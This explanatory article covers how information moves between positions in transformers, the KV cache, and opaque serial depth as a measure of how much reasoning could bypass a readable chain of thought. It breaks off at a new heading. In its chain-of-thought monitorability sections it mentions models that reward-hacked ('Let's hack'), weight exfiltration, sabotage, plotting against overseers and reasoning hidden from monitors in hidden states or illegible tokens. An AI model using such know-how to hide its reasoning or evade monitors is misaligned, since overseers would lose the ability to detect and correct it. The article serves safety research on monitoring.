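# Information flow across positions and the sampled-token bottleneck in autoregressive transformers

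## How a transformer passes information from one position to the next

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Most such models use the transformer, a 2017 design that sends each piece of text through a stack of layers. A layer working on one piece can use what lower layers computed for earlier pieces, but not what higher layers computed for them. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only by influencing which piece the model picks, since that piece then enters the stack as new input.

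Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The answer would help determine whether a model could carry out a long search over many pieces of text, and how much of that search a reader would see in the text.

### From text to columns of numbers

A token is a word or part of a word, and most English tokens are close to whole words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses "So long and thanks for" as a running example. Given these words, a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. If the draw gives "all", that token is added to the end of the text and the model computes new probabilities, with "the" now at 0.77. A model that generates text this way, from left to right with its own output as input, is autoregressive. The text a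 user supplies at the start is the prompt.

Each token in a sequence has a position. The model first looks up the token in a table that holds one list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. The same token always gets the same embedding, so the embedding of "it" contains no information about what "it" refers to in a particular sentence. The model's layers add that information. Each layer takes the list of numbers at a position and produces a revised list of the same length, called the hidden state at that position after that layer. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 126 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 16,384 numbers. The whole sequence can be pictured as side-by-side columns, one per position, each with an embedding at the bottom and a final hidden state at the top.

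A layer has two main parts, a feedforward part that works on one position at a time and attention, which is the only component that brings in information from other positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, show why a model needs attention with two sentences, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide." "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, so a layer needs information from other positions to represent the word properly.

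It does so by weighted averaging. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the vector with a matrix learned in training. To update position $t$, the layer compares the query at $t$ with the key at every position $i$ up to $t$, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and sums the values with those weights:

$$a_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

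Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer adds $a_t$ to the vector already at position $t$, and then adds the output of the feedforward part. The sum stops at $t$ because a mask sets the weight on every later position to zero. Without the mask, a model in training could read the next word from the input instead of predicting it.

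An output step at the top of the last column converts the final hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the scores into the probabilities used for sampling.

### Prompt processing and decoding

During inference, a model first computes all the prompt's columns together in a single pass, one layer after another, because the whole prompt is already available. It then generates its answer one token at a time, which is called decoding, and computes a new column for each new token. Earlier columns do not change, because the mask keeps later tokens from affecting them. The model therefore stores and reuses the keys and values that each layer computed at each position. This store is called the KV cache.

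The two phases run at very different speeds. Slides from a Princeton course, *L19 inference*, report that the DeepSeek R1 model on Microsoft's cloud takes one second to process the prompt and produce the first token, then 20 milliseconds for each further token. At that rate, decoding a 1,000-token answer takes about 20 seconds, even if the prompt is short.

### The rule of access

Write $h_t^{\ell}$ for the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, with $h_t^0$ for the embedding. If $F_\ell$ stands for everything layer $\ell$ does, then

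$$h_t^{\ell}=F_\ell\left(h_1^{\ell-1},\,h_2^{\ell-1},\dots,h_t^{\ell-1}\right)$$

The state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is computed from states one layer below at positions up to $t$, which are computed from states one layer further down, and so on to the embeddings. States from layer $\ell$ or above at earlier positions can affect this state only through the choice of tokens. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe the cached states as "depth-frozen", meaning that they remain available for as long as the text goes on, but only to layers higher than the one that produced them.

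Some descriptions of the rule say that a layer reads only "lower" layers at earlier positions, while others say "lower or equal" ones. Both describe the same wiring, but the first numbers each layer's output and the second numbers its input. Wang and colleagues label outputs, as the formula above does, so layer 5 cannot read any vector labeled 5. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) labels inputs, so $x_t^5$ is the vector that enters layer 5. That vector is the output of layer 4, which the formula above calls $h_t^4$. Layer 5 attends to $x^5$ at the current position and the earlier ones, which can make it look as if the layer were reading its own level. Software in effect follows the input convention too, because it caches the keys and values of layer 5 under layer 5, although the model computed them from the output of layer 4.

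Under either convention, the top layer's output never goes into the cache, because no later layer computes keys and values from it.

### The two channels

Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, sum up the traffic between positions as two channels. For a model with $L$ layers:

$$\text{Attention channel:}\quad h_{i\le j}^{\ell}\;\to\;h_j^{\ell+1}$$

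$$\text{Token channel:}\quad h_i^{L}\;\to\;p_i\;\to\;x_{i+1}\;\to\;h_{i+1}^{0}$$

The attention channel carries whole vectors from a layer at position $i$ to the next layer up at position $j$, where $j \ge i$. The token channel is the only path from higher layers back to lower ones. The top state at position $i$ determines the probabilities $p_i$, from which the token $x_{i+1}$ is sampled, and that token's embedding becomes the input to the first layer at position $i+1$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, each token carries at most about 17 bits.

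A model with three layers and four positions is small enough to check by hand.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | $h_1^3$ | $h_2^3$ | $h_3^3$ | $h_4^3$ |
| Layer 2 | $h_1^2$ | $h_2^2$ | $h_3^2$ | $h_4^2$ |
| Layer 1 | $h_1^1$ | $h_2^1$ | $h_3^1$ | $h_4^1$ |
| Embedding | $h_1^0$ | $h_2^0$ | $h_3^0$ | $h_4^0$ |

For example, attention lets information from the first token move three positions to the right and three layers up, with the model processing it at each layer. Layer 1 at position 1 turns the first embedding into $h_1^1$. Layer 2 at position 3 attends to $h_1^1$ when computing $h_3^2$, and layer 3 at position 4 attends to $h_3^2$ when computing $h_4^3$.

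Suppose that some useful information appears only at the top of the first column, in $h_1^3$, and that layer 1 at position 2 could use it. By the formula, $h_2^1$ depends only on the embeddings $h_1^0$ and $h_2^0$, and neither contains $h_1^3$ directly. Higher layers at position 2 cannot read $h_1^3$ either, because even layer 3 reads only the outputs of layer 2. The information can therefore reach position 2 only through the token channel. The state $h_1^3$ shapes the probabilities $p_1$, the model samples $x_2$ from them, and layer 1 reads the embedding of $x_2$, which is $h_2^0$. If position 2 belongs to the prompt, this route is closed too, because the user has already fixed $x_2$. The model then does not use $p_1$, and $h_1^3$ affects nothing that comes later.

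Each step through the attention channel goes up exactly one layer, so the number of layers limits the length of any path that never goes through a sampled token. A path from an embedding to layer 3 has three steps, whichever positions it visits. In the grid, there are 20 different paths from the embeddings to $h_4^3$, all three steps long. With 1,000 positions, there would be about 167 million paths to the last top state, still three steps each. More text gives the model more columns to combine and much more total computation, but it doesn't make any of these paths longer.

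Recurrent networks, an older design, pass a state from each position to the next within each layer, so a path can go right as well as up. In a recurrent network of the grid's size, a path could take six steps, three up and three to the right. With 1,000 positions, it could take 1,002. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) work out how path length grows in each design in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, as part of defining opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable intermediate such as a token. Their measure counts elementary operations inside the layers, so the transformer's path does lengthen slightly with the text, because attention sums over all earlier positions and adding $T$ numbers in pairs takes $\log_2 T$ rounds. Doubling the text adds one round per attention sum.

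### Why the restriction exists

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token in existing text and adjusting its parameters to make the true token more probable. During training, it continues from the true tokens rather than from its own predictions. For example, whatever it predicted for position 2, it receives the true token there before it predicts position 3. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* calls this by its standard name, teacher forcing.

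When the model is given the true text, every embedding is available at the start, so no position has to wait for sampling at the position before it. In the grid, the hardware can compute layer 1 at all four positions together, then layer 2, then layer 3. It computes all twelve hidden states in three rounds, and the model gets a prediction to learn from at every position.

This stops working if the top of each column is connected to the bottom of the next. Layer 1 at position 2 would have to wait for layer 3 at position 1, layer 1 at position 3 for layer 3 at position 2, and the twelve states would take twelve rounds. For a 126-layer model that trains on stretches of 8,192 tokens, the number of rounds would rise from 126 to just over a million. No company would train a large model that way. Speed was part of the case for the transformer from the beginning. The abstract of the 2017 paper that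 introduced it, reproduced in the lecture slides *Introduction to Transformers*, reports that dropping recurrence made the models "more parallelizable" and much quicker to train.

During decoding, however, the model cannot begin the column for position 2 until it has sampled $x_2$, and it cannot sample $x_2$ until it has computed $h_1^3$. So $h_1^3$ already exists when layer 1 starts on the new token, even though layer 1 is not allowed to read it. Computing the twelve states takes twelve rounds whether or not the bottom layer can read the top of the previous column. Wang and colleagues conclude that the constraint "buys nothing" at this stage, and Tirosh and colleagues likewise point out that feeding a state back during decoding would add only minor overhead.

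When a trained model is in use, the restriction still saves time on the prompt, especially a long one, because it lets the model process the prompt's positions in parallel. An engineer also cannot simply add the missing connection to a finished model because, as Wang and colleagues note, such a model has never had hidden states as part of its input and so has not learned to use them.

### Serial work, parallel work and search

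A serial step cannot start until the previous step has finished. Parallel steps do not need one another's results, so with enough hardware they can all happen at once. Within a single pass of a transformer, extra positions add parallel steps, and only extra layers add serial steps.

A problem may need fewer serial steps than the usual method takes. Suppose the task is to find the final order of five objects after a sequence of shuffles. Tirosh and colleagues write the procedure as $s_i=a_i\circ s_{i-1}$, where applying shuffle $a_i$ to the arrangement $s_{i-1}$ gives the next arrangement, $s_i$. Done this way, eight shuffles take eight serial steps. But two consecutive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle, so a machine can combine the eight in four pairs at once, then the four results in two pairs, then the last two. This takes three rounds, plus one more to apply the combined shuffle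 to the starting order. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, however, that under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, some problems that a computer can solve efficiently step by step have no comparable shortcut. Their example is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions over time when the outcomes are partly random.

Search means looking through options for one that does well against some objective. In an iterative search, each round needs the result of the previous round. For example, when someone guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 from answers of "higher" or "lower", each guess depends on the previous answer, and ten guesses are always enough. With 1,000 helpers each testing one number, the search would take only one round, but 1,000 tests. When there are too many options to test at once, as with the possible lines of play in a chess game,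 the searcher has to use early results to decide what to look at next.

In the three-layer grid, a loop that needs one layer per round could run for three rounds between one sampled token and the next. Each layer has its own parameters, so training would have to build the operation for a round into all three. The result of the third round would be at the top of a column, where no later layer can attend to it. A fourth round would have to run in a new column, which would start from the token just sampled and, at each layer, could attend to what the layers below had computed at earlier positions.

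## The view that long chains of reasoning must be written in tokens

Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It can contain equations, plans or half-finished ideas. A computation that has used up the layers in one column can continue from the token the model has just written. On one view, a long serial computation can continue only this way, so anyone who reads the chain of thought will see at least part of the work.

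### The argument from the wiring

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations base a safety method on this view. They propose that an automated monitor read the chain of thought and flag signs that a model intends to misbehave. This already works some of the time. For example, models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

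A model may write down its reasoning because it has a tendency to, which further training could remove, or because it cannot do the task any other way. Korbak and colleagues call the first case propensity and the second necessity, and only the second follows from the architecture.

Korbak and colleagues' argument for necessity starts from the rule of access, which makes the chain of thought "the only way that information can flow down". A path with more steps than the model has layers must therefore go through a token. They connect this to dangerous behavior because a model sabotaging a project, or copying its own weights to an outside server unnoticed, would probably have to plan and revise. That requires working memory to hold intermediate results for further work. The KV cache also stores intermediate results, but every trip through it uses up a layer. Only the chain of thought lets the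 model start again from the first layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives theorems on how much this adds to what a transformer can compute.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand it. The transformer architecture supports the first claim. The second depends on training, since the architecture would allow a model to use "blue" to mean "carry the one". A model tends to use words as people do because it first learns to predict human writing.

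The paper acknowledges three gaps. The visible reasoning might look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the hidden states. Some harmful actions may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. As models learn to do more within a single forward pass, fewer tasks will be difficult enough to require written reasoning. This last gap raises the question of how long a computation has to be before a model can't complete it in one pass.

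### Counting serial steps with circuits

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined opaque serial depth to answer this question with a number. They based it on circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, because the number of layers is a poor unit. There is no fixed definition of a layer. A normalization step, which rescales a vector to a standard size, could count as its own layer or as part of its neighbor. An attention layer also does more operations in sequence than a plain matrix multiplication.

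A circuit breaks a calculation down into elementary operations, called gates. Numbers enter on input wires, and each gate computes one result from its incoming numbers and passes it on to other gates, never in a loop. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow gates that combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger of the two, and gates that apply a function made of smooth pieces to a single number. One such function is the ReLU, common in neural networks, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged. All numbers have the same fixed precision.

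The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can operate at the same time, so depth measures how long the calculation would take with unlimited hardware. Adding four numbers in pairs takes three gates but has a depth of two, and adding $n$ numbers this way has a depth of $\log_2 n$, rounded up.

Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

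| Stage | Multiply by weights | Add up | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. But many different circuits can compute the same function, and some are needlessly deep. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define the depth of a network as that of the shallowest circuit that does its job:

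$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P\text{ in }C}\;\text{Length}(P)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the function the network computes with weights $\theta$, $C$ is any circuit that computes the same function, and $P$ is any path through that circuit. The number of gates in $C$ may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without this limit the definition would be useless, because a lookup table with the right output for every possible input is also a shallow circuit, with depth about $n$ and size about $2^n$ for $n$ inputs.

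Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the depth. All the depths that follow are upper bounds, and they can be loose. For example, the tiny network turns one number into one number, and its graph consists of straight pieces. The rules allow any such function as a single gate, so the network's true depth is 1, not 9. This shortcut doesn't work on a language model, which takes in thousands of numbers at every position, but others might.

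Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth by treating the writing of a whole answer as one large circuit. The circuit contains a copy of the model for every token, and the token from each copy feeds into all later copies. They mark some points in the circuit as readable. In an ordinary transformer, these are the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. Each readable point is a function of the readable points before it, and the opaque serial depth is the greatest depth among these functions. For an ordinary transformer, it equals the depth of one pass through the model, however much text the model writes.

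This lets us calculate the minimum number of tokens that a long chain of reasoning must pass through. Suppose a model has an opaque serial depth of 10,000, and a task needs a million serial operations in every circuit of permissible size. The longest path then falls into at least 100 stretches, with a token between each stretch and the next, so the model must write at least 99 intermediate tokens. These tokens need not describe the task in a way a reader would recognize.

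### The depth of actual transformers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues carried out the count by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with open weights, which anyone can download. The smallest, with a billion parameters, has 26 layers and hidden states of 1,152 numbers. Adding up 1,152 numbers takes 11 rounds, and the longest path through a layer contains seven sums of this kind, along with sums over other vectors and over the text. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, and have a depth of 181. Looking up the embedding and producing the output add 48:

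$$22\times169+4\times181+48=4{,}490$$

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Much of the increase in parameters comes from wider vectors, and doubling a vector's width adds one round of pairwise addition to each sum over its entries.

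The same reasoning gives a general bound for a transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of $D$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens. Within one layer, computing queries, keys and values means multiplying vectors by matrices. Each output number is a sum of $D$ products, which costs one round of multiplication and $\log_2 D$ rounds of addition. Comparing a query with a key is another sum over at most $D$ products. The softmax has to add up $T$ scores, and the weighted average has to add up $T$ values, at $\log_2 T$ rounds each. The feedforward part sums over $D$ numbers, or over a fixed multiple of $D$, which adds only a constant. One layer therefore costs

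$$a+b\log_2 D+c\log_2 T$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that depend on the design but not on the model's size. Stacking $L$ layers multiplies the cost by $L$, which gives $O(L(\log T+\log D))$. The $O$ notation leaves out constant factors. The path can't get longer by moving on to the next token's pass, because it would have to go through a readable token to get there. Text length hardly matters here. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, doubling the text adds 8 to a depth of more than 4,000.

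Most of the operations counted in a figure like 4,490 are rounds of addition, mainly inside matrix multiplications and normalization steps, so the figure is not a number of reasoning steps. If one round of a search needs at least one layer, the smallest Gemma 3 model can fit at most 26 rounds into a pass, and training may not have taught it to fit in even two. A task that looks long may also have a shallow solution, like the eight shuffles that a machine can combine in pairs. So although a computation deeper than the bound has to use tokens, a shallower one may or may not need them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that actual networks are often far less efficient than the best possible circuit.

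Upper bounds also make comparisons between models risky. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that computes a bound from a model's code in seconds, with results about 28% above their hand counts for Gemma 3. It gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers and was evaluated on 128,000 tokens. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token goes through only a few of many alternative feedforward blocks, but that model had 28 layers and was evaluated on 512 tokens. They concluded that the mixture-of-experts design probably reduces depth, though the differences in layers and tokens could also explain the lower bound. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used the same program and reports a higher bound for a mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, at 21,235, than for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which is not one, at 13,750.

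### Designs that open other paths

The measure is more useful for comparing architectures, because the differences between them are large enough to be clear even when the bounds are loose. The table gives Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bounds for five designs. The last column applies the same reasoning to a model with three layers and 1,000 positions, but counts layers and sideways moves, instead of elementary operations, on the model's longest opaque path.

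| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth | Three layers, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $O(L(\log T+\log D))$ | 3 |
| Recurrent blocks in place of attention | $O((L+T)\log D)$ | 1,002 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | $O(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T+\log D))$ | 3,000 |
| Opaque memory kept between conversations | None in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ | No fixed limit |
| Text diffusion that passes on only tokens | Same as one pass | 3 |

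With recurrent blocks, a path can also run from one token to the next. In continuous latent reasoning, a form of latent feedback, the model skips sampling and feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input for $T_{\text{cot}}$ steps. If nobody can read those states, each step adds the depth of a full forward pass to the unreadable computation.

An opaque memory stores vectors that the model can use in later conversations. New vectors may build on older ones, so the opaque chain can grow for as long as people use the system. A text diffusion model produces a whole passage at once and then revises it over several rounds. If each round passes on only a draft made of tokens, and a person can read the drafts, then the longest opaque path is a single round.

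Defenders of this view therefore see the missing connection from the top of one column to the bottom of the next as a safeguard. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider the effect on monitoring before they adopt an architecture that reasons in hidden states. Other researchers see the missing connection as a flaw to fix.

### A version for use before training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which points are readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), working at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, propose a fixed test in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, so that a company could calculate a planned model's depth before training it. They are interested in tasks such as plotting against the people in charge. They argue that a model could weigh many strategies in parallel but would eventually have to develop and revise one of them,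 which is serial work.

Under their test, the outputs at some point in a system count as readable if they meet three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that point. Text qualifies, and so do code and images.
- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented symbols with no human meaning.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it uses the tokens as a code for something else, such as its own hidden states.

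They also point out that, under these conditions, training must not send gradients, which indicate how to change each part of a network, back through the tokens. Otherwise training could gradually reshape the tokens into whatever helps the next pass most, regardless of what they mean to people. Sampling normally blocks these gradients.

Under this test, text counts as readable wherever it is sent, so a model that summarizes its own earlier work in words, or a group of models that send each other written messages, has the same depth as a single pass. If the models exchanged hidden states instead, the depth would add up along the longest chain of exchanges.

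Sheffield and colleagues also use different gates, which can compute any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and they allow at most $10^{26}$ gates in a circuit. The model's weights are constants inside the gates, so one gate can multiply two inputs by their weights, add the products and apply a ReLU. In an earlier version of the paper, Redwood Research used these rules to recount Gemma 3 1B and got 1,954, less than half of 4,490. The reduction comes from merging gates, packing two 16-bit numbers into each 32-bit one, and computing normalization factors alongside other work. Both figures are valid upper bounds, but under different rules.

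For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, the new rules give approximately

$$L\cdot\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Take a small model with 24 layers, a width of 1,536 and a text of 8,192 tokens. The logarithm of 1,536 is about 10.6, which rounds up to 11, and the logarithm of 8,192 is exactly 13:

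$$24\times(4\times11+13+17)=24\times74=1{,}776$$

Doubling the text length would add 24 to this figure, and doubling the number of layers would add 1,776. For Gemma 3 1B at its full text length, the formula gives 1,976, close to the detailed count. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, it gives 10,836 at 8,192 tokens.

Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-weight model with a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and say they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The figure of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B doesn't contradict this, since it comes from the DeepMind program, which uses the older gates and gives looser bounds. If the 24-layer model used latent reasoning, feeding its last hidden state back for 1,000 steps, its depth would be around 1.8 million, a hundred times the highest figure for these open models.

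Ordinary scaling increases depth more slowly. Redwood Research found that depth in open models rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth would grow about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Developers have mostly lengthened serial computation by having models write more tokens.

### Mamba, DeltaNets and looped models

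Some architectures look recurrent but have much less depth than the table suggests. Mamba, an alternative to attention, carries a hidden state from each position to the next. In software, it usually updates this state one token at a time. The update is linear, however, and has the form $s_t=A_t s_{t-1}+b_t$, where $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the current input but not on the state. Two updates in a row collapse into a single update of the same form:

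$$s_t=(A_tA_{t-1})\,s_{t-2}+(A_tb_{t-1}+b_t)$$

A machine can therefore combine the updates in pairs, as with the shuffles, so a thousand updates take about ten rounds. Depth is measured on the shallowest possible circuit, so this shortcut counts even if no software uses it, and Sheffield and colleagues place Mamba's depth only moderately above that of a comparable transformer. An older recurrent network applies a nonlinear function at every step, so its updates don't combine this way.

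DeltaNets use a more complicated update, which can still be combined in parallel with somewhat more computation. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model that uses them, has noticeably more depth per layer than standard transformers. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, though Redwood Research adds that getting the same depth from extra layers would probably be worse.

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Running the full stack $k$ times multiplies the depth by $k$. The model need not be unusually deep, since 60 layers run twice have about the same depth as 120 layers run once. But a developer can add loops far more easily than layers, and even doubling the depth would equal several years of the usual growth.

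The argument from the wiring fails for one proposed kind of looped model, in which different loops share one KV cache to save memory. Suppose the sixth loop at one position overwrites what the first loop stored there. At the next position, the first loop then reads the result of the sixth. Information has gone from late in the computation back to an early stage without passing through a token, and it can do so again at every later position. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that depth in this design grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The model would still have to write tokens to get more positions, but those tokens could be anything. So a low limit on loops per token is reassuring only if each loop keeps its own cache. The same caveat applies to general statements about depth, such as OpenAI's assurance that the computation graph of GPT-6 Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

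The measure can also be too high because it counts steps that do little computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model, runs an iterative normalization procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200, but the procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it cannot hide any reasoning. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in the definition and suggests that future versions might weight a path by how much computation happens along it.

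In a companion proposal, Redwood Research asks AI companies to publish how they would recognize an architecture that allows much more hidden reasoning, with opaque serial depth as the starting point. It also asks them to state what evidence could convince them that such an architecture is still safe to monitor.

### Readable tokens and understandable reasoning

A system's calculated depth depends heavily on which points are treated as readable. For example, DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, revises a block of text in up to 48 rounds. Each round passes to the next a draft in tokens, plus one vector per position that averages the token embeddings, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. Engels and colleagues calculated a depth bound of 608,016 if the material passed between rounds is treated as opaque, which is 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding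 Gemma 4 model. If that material is treated as readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma model. In practice DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would reduce the higher bound to about a third of its value.

To choose between the two, Engels and colleagues tested what the vectors carry. They rebuilt each vector using only the tokens the model gave more than a 3% probability, and the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then compared the surviving tokens with the final text for 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest rounds, more than 85% of them matched or closely resembled a token within ten positions in the final text. Most of what passes between rounds therefore consists of guesses about the text to come. They acknowledge that the argument is "not airtight", since the remaining tokens could still carry hidden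 reasoning.

Sheffield and colleagues nonetheless classify DiffusionGemma as deep, because its vectors were never human-readable. They expect techniques for decoding such vectors to work less well on larger models. The two groups accept the same facts about the model, but the depths they assign to it differ by a factor of 26.

Researchers disagree in the same way about designs that feed a weighted mixture of several tokens into the next pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the mixtures readable, since they consist of tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues do not, because models are never given such mixtures as input when they train on text.

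A narrow channel is not necessarily readable. Some researchers have trained models to reason in invented tokens with no assigned meaning. Each of these tokens carries about as few bits as a word, so a definition based only on bits would give such a model a low depth. Sheffield and colleagues mention that option but prefer to treat the invented tokens as opaque. However, their test depends on how a model was built, not on what it writes. If reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, gradually turns its chain of thought into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable and the depth stays low. They accept this deliberately because nobody can know before training how legible the text will be. A low depth therefore guarantees that long reasoning goes through tokens that started out as human language, but not that anyone can still follow them.

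Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest ways to check this once a model exists. One is to test whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. Another is to replace the text with a paraphrase that means the same to a person. If the model then does worse, it may have relied on something in the original wording that people can't see, although unfamiliar phrasing alone can also lower a model's performance.

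Even perfectly readable tokens show only the state of a computation at certain moments. Engels and colleagues distinguish between understanding these snapshots and understanding the process that leads from one to the next. They asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. In the fourth round, the answer in the draft was 9. Over the next three rounds, the model filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. A reader can see that the answer changed and may guess why, but the reason isn't written in any draft.

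In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it, so a digit that was necessary for the result doesn't appear in the finished text.

An ordinary chain of thought is easier to follow. Its tokens appear in order and never change, and models often lay out their reasoning step by step, as people do in writing. The text can then explain the reasoning, not just give snapshots of it. But models learned this way of writing from human text, and the architecture doesn't enforce it. The text could stop explaining the reasoning without any change in the model's opaque serial depth.

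## The view that attention already carries rich state forward

On a second view, a model's memory includes both the text and the vectors that attention passes between positions, which readers don't see. A writer known as janus made the main case for this view in a 2025 post, *How information flows through transformers*. vgel's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* summarizes the argument in a paragraph about "two information highways". One runs up through the layers at each position, along the residual stream, the vector that every layer adds to. The other runs across positions at each layer, through the stored keys and values. Later computation can read earlier internal states this way, so janus rejects the claim that language models cannot, even in principle, report on them.

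### What a model keeps after each token

A language model keeps the keys and values it computed for earlier tokens in its KV cache, although people often say that it rereads the whole conversation for every new token and keeps only the words. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues call the idea that no state persists between tokens a "common misconception". For each token, Llama 3.1 405B stores 1,024 numbers for the keys and 1,024 for the values in each of its 126 layers. That makes 258,048 numbers, or about 4.1 million bits at 16 bits per number, while the token itself carries about 17 bits.

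The comparison overstates what the cache adds, because the text and the model's weights determine all these numbers, and software could delete and recompute them. The cache is also compressed, since each hidden state has 16,384 numbers and its keys and values have only 2,048. But a later layer that reads the cache gets conclusions as well as words. In the sentence about the chicken that was too tired to cross the road, if a middle layer at "it" has computed that the word refers to the chicken, higher layers at all later positions can read that result.

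A more careful version of the objection concerns the feedforward part of each layer. In Llama 3.1 405B, this part expands a vector to 53,248 numbers and then shrinks it back to 16,384. The expanded version never enters the cache, so later positions cannot read whatever the smaller output leaves out. But the expansion is only one shallow step, so they lose a little work inside one layer rather than a long line of reasoning.

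The one-layer shift is a more serious limitation. Suppose a model detects at layer 20 that a text is about politics. At the next position, layer 21 and above can use that result, but layer 20 cannot and has to compute it again. If the model has to revise a conclusion at every token, each revision therefore happens at least one layer higher than the last, and soon no layers are left.

### Many routes of the same length

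janus's argument puts weight on the number of routes that information can take. Consider a route from an embedding to a hidden state ten layers up and ten positions to the right. The information climbs one layer at each step. During that step it can stay where it is or move right by any number of positions, as long as the moves add up to ten by the end. Counting the routes therefore means counting the ways to divide $n$ moves to the right among $m$ layers:

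$$\binom{n+m-1}{m-1}$$

For ten layers and ten moves, this gives $\binom{19}{9}=92{,}378$.

| Layers climbed | Positions moved right | Routes | Layers on each route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 92,378 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | about 4.3 trillion | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | about 20 million | 20 |

The formula in vgel's summary, $\binom{m+n}{n}$, gives 184,756 when $m$ and $n$ are both 10. It allows one more attention step after the last climb, so it matches the count above for eleven layers.

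All these routes give a model a lot of redundancy. A later position can read a fact directly from the position where the model computed it, or from an intermediate position that has already combined it with other information. If one route transmits the fact poorly, another may still deliver it. But the routes don't multiply capacity, because they all end in the same fixed-size vector.

They also do not lengthen the chain of computation, just as they did not in the three-layer grid. The information may even go through less processing than one would expect from the number of layers, since each layer adds to the vector and can leave most of it unchanged.

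### A test with a forced word

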